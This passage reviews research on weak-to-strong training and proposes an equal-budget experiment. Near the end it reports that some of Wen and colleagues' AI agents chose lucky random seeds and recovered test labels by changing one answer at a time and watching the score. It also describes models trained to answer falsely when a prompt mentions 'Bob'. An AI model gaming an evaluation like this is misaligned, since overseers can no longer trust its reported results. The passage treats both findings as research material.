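Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, looked for the best mix of gold and weak labels on a fixed budget, using hypothetical prices of $1 per gold label and 10 cents per weak label. They fine-tuned the student, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and then on other inputs with gold labels. Each stage ended when the student stopped improving on validation examples with the same kind of label, and those validation labels counted toward the budget.

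They found three regimes. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, because even these were too few for the student to finish learning from them. With $256 to $512, the best mix was a large number of weak labels and some gold ones. From about $1,024, gold labels alone were best. The exact boundaries depend on the tasks. The table gives average accuracy on three question-answering tasks, with standard deviations of mostly 1 to 3 points:

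| Budget | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, then gold labels | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| Share of weak labels in the best mix | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Same, with two example questions in each prompt | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Same, with gold labels for the most uncertain inputs | 60% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 87% |

The best mix at $257 contained roughly 135 gold labels and 1,200 weak ones, so a gold set of a few hundred falls in the middle regime, where both kinds of label help. With several thousand gold labels, the student may not need the weak labels, and without them there is no copying of the weak supervisor to penalize.

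The version in the last row gold-labeled the inputs on which the student was least confident after the weak stage. This helped slightly at $257, but it would miss any supervisor error that the student had copied confidently.

Larger models needed fewer gold labels. On yes-or-no questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, 256 or 1,024 gold labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about 10 examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose caution that the model's earlier training or details of the service may explain part of this result.

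These models are now more than two years old. If the trend has continued, current students may need only a few gold labels for tasks they already know how to do, and a penalty could add little there. It would help more where gold labels exist only for easy inputs, or where a few examples do not bring out what the student knows.

### Stopping before the student copies

Large students tend to copy their weak supervisor late in training, so gold labels can help decide when to stop. Burns and colleagues found that on language tasks, stopping at the peak of gold-label accuracy raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 compared with stopping based on the weak labels. For predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the gain over full training was about 5 points.

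They call this "cheating" because they chose the stopping point with the same labels they used to measure the result, which also slightly overstates the gain. Choosing it with a separate gold set would be legitimate. Suppose one checkpoint is 2 points more accurate than a later one, and the two give different answers on 6% of inputs. Comparing them on 500 gold labels would identify the better checkpoint about 97% of the time, but with 50 labels this falls to about 70%.

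Unlike a penalty, early stopping uses the gold set only to choose among a few checkpoints, so the student never trains on those inputs and cannot memorize them. But it does not help if the student learns the task and the supervisor's mistakes at the same time.

Some of the same benefit is possible without gold labels. Burns and colleagues tried a confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the weak labels. On language tasks with their weakest supervisor and strongest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Where the gap between student and supervisor was large, using gold labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training gained about 15 points with ordinary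 training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. A penalty would probably also gain less when added to a confidence loss than on its own.

### Filtering the weak labels

Instead of discouraging the student from copying wrong labels, we can try to remove them before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, did this with a small neural network that predicts whether a weak label is correct. The method has four steps:

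1. The supervisor answers questions that have gold labels, and each answer is marked right or wrong.
2. The network learns to predict these marks from the supervisor's hidden state at the end of its answer.
3. The network scores the supervisor's answers to new questions, which have no gold labels.
4. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters supervised a 13-billion-parameter student from the same family, OLMo2. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks:

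| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 73.8% |
| Student, unfiltered weak labels | 74.7% |
| Student, filtered weak labels | 80.9% |
| Student, gold labels | 81.2% |

All three students were trained on the same number of examples. The 0.3-point gap between filtered and gold labels is small but statistically significant. Filtering matched or beat gold labels in six of eight pairings on these benchmarks. The student was far better than its supervisor before any training, so PGR is high even for unfiltered labels, at 0.83. But measured from the student's own starting point, unfiltered labels produced only 12% of the gain from gold labels, while filtered labels produced 96%.

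Filtering worked less well in some other cases. On chess puzzles, the same 13B student reached 41.5% accuracy with filtered labels, compared with 38.3% with unfiltered labels and 54.5% with gold labels. Qwen3 students did better, and the largest was more accurate with filtered labels (44.1%) than with gold labels (39.9%). The filter had kept easier puzzles, and some of the moves it kept were stronger than those in the answer key.

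The trust function worked on new benchmarks but not on a new kind of task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues evaluated it by AUC, the probability that a correct weak label gets a higher score than a wrong one. It had an AUC of 0.92 for one supervisor when trained on MMLU and tested on the five other multiple-choice benchmarks. Its AUC was 0.56, close to chance, when trained on chess and tested on multiple-choice questions.

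The MMLU source data contained about 100,000 labeled questions, so these results do not come from a small gold set. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used the target tasks' gold labels to decide how many examples to keep, though not which ones. As an alternative, they propose setting a score threshold with a small gold set from the target task.

In a separate test on chess, the trust function's AUC rose with the number of gold labels, from 0.76 with 100 labels to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. Even the versions with 100 or 1,000 labels could be useful. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time, and the scores of right and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width. Keeping the better-scoring half would then reduce the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 8% with 100 gold labels, and to about 5% with 1,000.

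The mistakes that remain after filtering look most like correct answers, and a student may copy those most readily. Filtering also removes many hard inputs, because the supervisor tends to get those wrong, so the student gets less practice on them. A penalty keeps all the inputs, and the two methods could work together, with the penalty acting on errors that pass the filter.

### Using weak labels only when the student needs them

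Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used gold labels to learn about the student instead of the supervisor. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model science questions with known answers, taken from the ARC dataset, and trained it to predict which ones it would get right. On a new task, they trained the model on its own answer when its predicted chance of knowing the answer was above 80%. Otherwise they trained it on the weak label, which they first smoothed by adjusting it slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

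The table shows accuracy on three tasks with a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters:

| Training | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Smoothing only, no gold labels | 89.9% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| ARC as a second task, no selection | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Full method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Gold labels for the task itself | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

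The full method gained about 2.5 points on each task, but training on the ARC data alongside the weak labels, without using it for selection, came within 0.6 to 1.6 points of the full method. Without this comparison, we would have credited the whole gain to selection. A conditional penalty needs the same kind of control, because exposure to gold-labeled inputs could improve a student even if the penalty has no effect.

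The model's ability to predict its own success transferred unevenly across tasks. After training on ARC, its AUC was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of math problems. When it was trained on GSM8K itself, its AUC there was 0.69. The method therefore needs gold labels from a task fairly similar to the target. It also cannot correct errors the student makes with high confidence, including those it shares with its supervisor.

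### Correcting for the supervisor's error rates

An older approach keeps every weak label but changes how the student learns from it. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) describes one version, the Gold Loss Correction. This method first trains a classifier to predict the noisy labels, then averages its predictions over the gold examples in each true class to estimate how often the noisy source gives each label to that class. For a yes-or-no task, these estimates are the same pair of numbers as the baseline B(y) in the adversary's pseudocode.

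A new model then predicts the true label, and a fixed calculation turns its prediction into a prediction of the noisy label. If the supervisor is right on 80% of each class and the student gives the answer 1 a probability of s, the predicted probability that W = 1 is

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

Training compares this number with W. A student that puts all its probability on the right answer therefore assigns a 20% chance to the supervisor disagreeing, and each disagreement adds less to its loss. On gold examples, the model trains directly on the true label, without this calculation.

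The next table gives error rates, in percent, for judging whether film reviews are positive. Each rate is averaged over noise levels from zero to the maximum. A gold share of 5% is about 390 reviews.

| Noise | Gold share | Gold labels only | All labels, uncorrected | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 5% | 45.4 | 27.5 | 24.2 |
| Random replacement | 10% | 35.2 | 27.2 | 23.5 |
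| Random replacement | 25% | 26.1 | 26.5 | 21.7 |
| Reversal | 5% | 45.4 | 50.2 | 24.9 |
| Reversal | 10% | 35.2 | 49.9 | 23.5 |
| Reversal | 25% | 26.1 | 48.7 | 21.7 |

The large gains under reversal come mostly from noise levels at which more than half of the labels are wrong, where a few gold labels are enough to show that the labels should be flipped. A weak supervisor is normally better than chance, so random replacement is the closer comparison to weak supervision. Under random replacement, the correction reduced error by 3 to 5 points.

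A more serious difference is that Hendrycks and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random within each class, whereas a weak model makes its mistakes on particular inputs. Burns and colleagues consider such errors much harder to deal with than uniform noise, and the correction does not stop a student from learning them. In the example, an imitator that outputs 1 where W = 1 and 0 where W = 0 has an average corrected loss of 0.32 bits, compared with 0.72 for a perfect student. Without the correction, the imitator's loss would be zero, and a student using only the truth could do no better than 0.72. The correction thus reduces the advantage of copying from 0.72 to 0.40 bits per input, and a penalty would have to offset the remaining 0.40.

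A natural extension is to let the error rates vary with the input. The method by Wen and colleagues that reached a PGR of 0.78 does this without gold labels. When they tried it on a production dataset with Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the weak signal from the base model's own preferences, which the method needs to estimate where the supervisor errs. Gold labels could provide a better signal, but they would have to cover each kind of input that has a different error rate.

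Gold labels can also set the weights of several supervisors. Li and Cai show that weighting by accuracy instead can give almost no weight to the supervisor the student should rely on most, if that supervisor's errors are large but of a kind the student filters out.

### Added losses that did not help

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested a range of changes to weak-to-strong training with a Llama 3 8B student and a Qwen1.5 0.5B supervisor. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The changes were:

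- training a fresh student on the first student's answers, twice in a row
- three modified losses, including a version of the confidence loss
- simple classifiers, called probes, that predict the weak label from the pretrained student's hidden states, used either in place of the student or to relabel its training data
- removing the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with a probe

None of them consistently improved on ordinary training. The confidence loss came closest, beating it on 16 of the 21 datasets. Its average benefit was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), which suggests that it lost by more on the other five than it usually gained. The researchers suggest that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, and that the confidence loss may work better with larger models, as it did for Burns and colleagues.

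An earlier EleutherAI project had a similar outcome. EleutherAI trained probes to read the truth from the hidden states of models that deliberately gave wrong answers when a prompt mentioned "Bob" but correct ones when it mentioned "Alice". The researchers trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They added terms that rewarded a probe for giving consistent answers to a statement and its negation, and to different phrasings of the same statement. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a simple probe that used only the average difference between true and false examples.

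These trials are a reason not to assume that a penalty will work because it is well motivated in theory. They are weaker evidence against a conditional adversary, because the changes to weak-to-strong training used only weak labels, while an adversary adds information about where those labels are wrong. A benefit may also be hard to detect, since even a perfect penalty will make little difference if ordinary training already leaves few copied errors. Results varied so much between datasets that success on one or two would be weak evidence that a penalty works.

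### An experiment with equal budgets

A fair trial would give every method the same weak labels and the same number of gold labels, for example 50, 200, 1,000 or 5,000. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, random gold sets of these sizes contain about 10, 40, 200 and 1,000 supervisor errors. Every gold label that affects the student would count toward this number, whether a method uses it for training, choosing settings or deciding when to stop training. A trust function trained on 100,000 labeled questions from another benchmark would qualify only if all the other methods could use those questions too.

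The conditional penalty would need part of its budget for separate data, as the previous section explained. For a yes-or-no task, it could be the direct gap penalty or a small adversary. Its rivals use the gold labels differently, and each should do best under different conditions:

| Method | Use of the gold labels | Should do best if |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | Train the student | The student already knows the task well |
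| Weak labels, then gold | Train the student in a second stage | Corrections carry over to new inputs |
| Early stopping | Choose a checkpoint | The student copies late in training |
| Filtering | Learn which weak labels are right | The supervisor's hidden states reveal its mistakes |
| Selective use | Learn which answers the student knows | The student can judge its own knowledge |
| Loss correction | Estimate error rates in each class | Mistakes are nearly random within a class |
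| Conditional penalty | Find and penalize dependence on W | The student copies in a similar way on all inputs |

Two students that use no gold labels belong in the comparison as well, one with ordinary weak-label training and one with a confidence loss.

The experiment also needs two control adversaries. One is an unconditional adversary, which would see the student's output on the same gold inputs but not the true label. It should reduce accuracy because it enforces demographic parity. If it does as well as the conditional version, conditioning on the true label is not helping as expected, perhaps because neither adversary has much effect.

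The other control is a placebo, an adversary trained on shuffled weak labels. Shuffling them within each true class keeps the supervisor's error rates but breaks the link between its errors and particular inputs. The adversary then has nothing real to find, so its penalty would usually be close to zero. The placebo therefore needs a larger penalty weight, chosen so that it changes the student about as much per step as the real adversary does. If the placebo helps just as much, the benefit comes from disturbing the fit to the weak labels, and early stopping could probably provide it with less compute.

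Researchers should run each method with two kinds of gold set, one drawn at random from the pool and one containing only easy inputs. They would mainly report accuracy and the error gap in each class on held-out inputs, separately for easy and hard inputs. In a simulation, researchers already have the true labels and are only withholding them, so they can use a test set of 10,000 or more inputs.

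Some tasks should be ones where the student is known to copy the supervisor's errors. Researchers could create such a task by using a supervisor that is consistently wrong about a particular topic, in a way that the student can easily learn. A penalty that fails there is unlikely to work elsewhere. On other tasks, they should first check that ordinary training produces a larger error gap than training on gold labels, since otherwise there may be nothing for the penalty to remove.

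Testing seven methods and two control adversaries with four budgets, two kinds of gold set and five random seeds would take 360 runs per task. At up to two hours per run in the environment released by Wen and colleagues, that is about 720 hours before any tuning, and somewhat more because several methods train more than one model. The researchers must also limit access to the test labels, because some of Wen and colleagues' AI agents selected lucky random seeds, and some recovered individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers should therefore settle every method's design on some tasks and then score it once on others.

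The penalty would succeed most clearly if it produced higher accuracy on held-out inputs than every rival at the same budget, and a smaller error gap than the placebo. A smaller gap alone would not be enough, because a student can close the gap by adding errors. If the penalty succeeds with random gold sets but not with easy ones, it would be useful only where experts can label a representative sample.

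The penalty could also be useful in combination with another method, even if it does worse than the best single method. To test this, researchers could split a set of gold labels between the penalty and the strongest rival, and compare the result with using the whole set for the rival. The penalty is probably most promising with 200 or 1,000 gold labels. With 50, there are too few supervisor errors to measure the gap, and with 5,000, the results of Mallen and Belrose suggest that training directly on the gold labels will be hard to beat.
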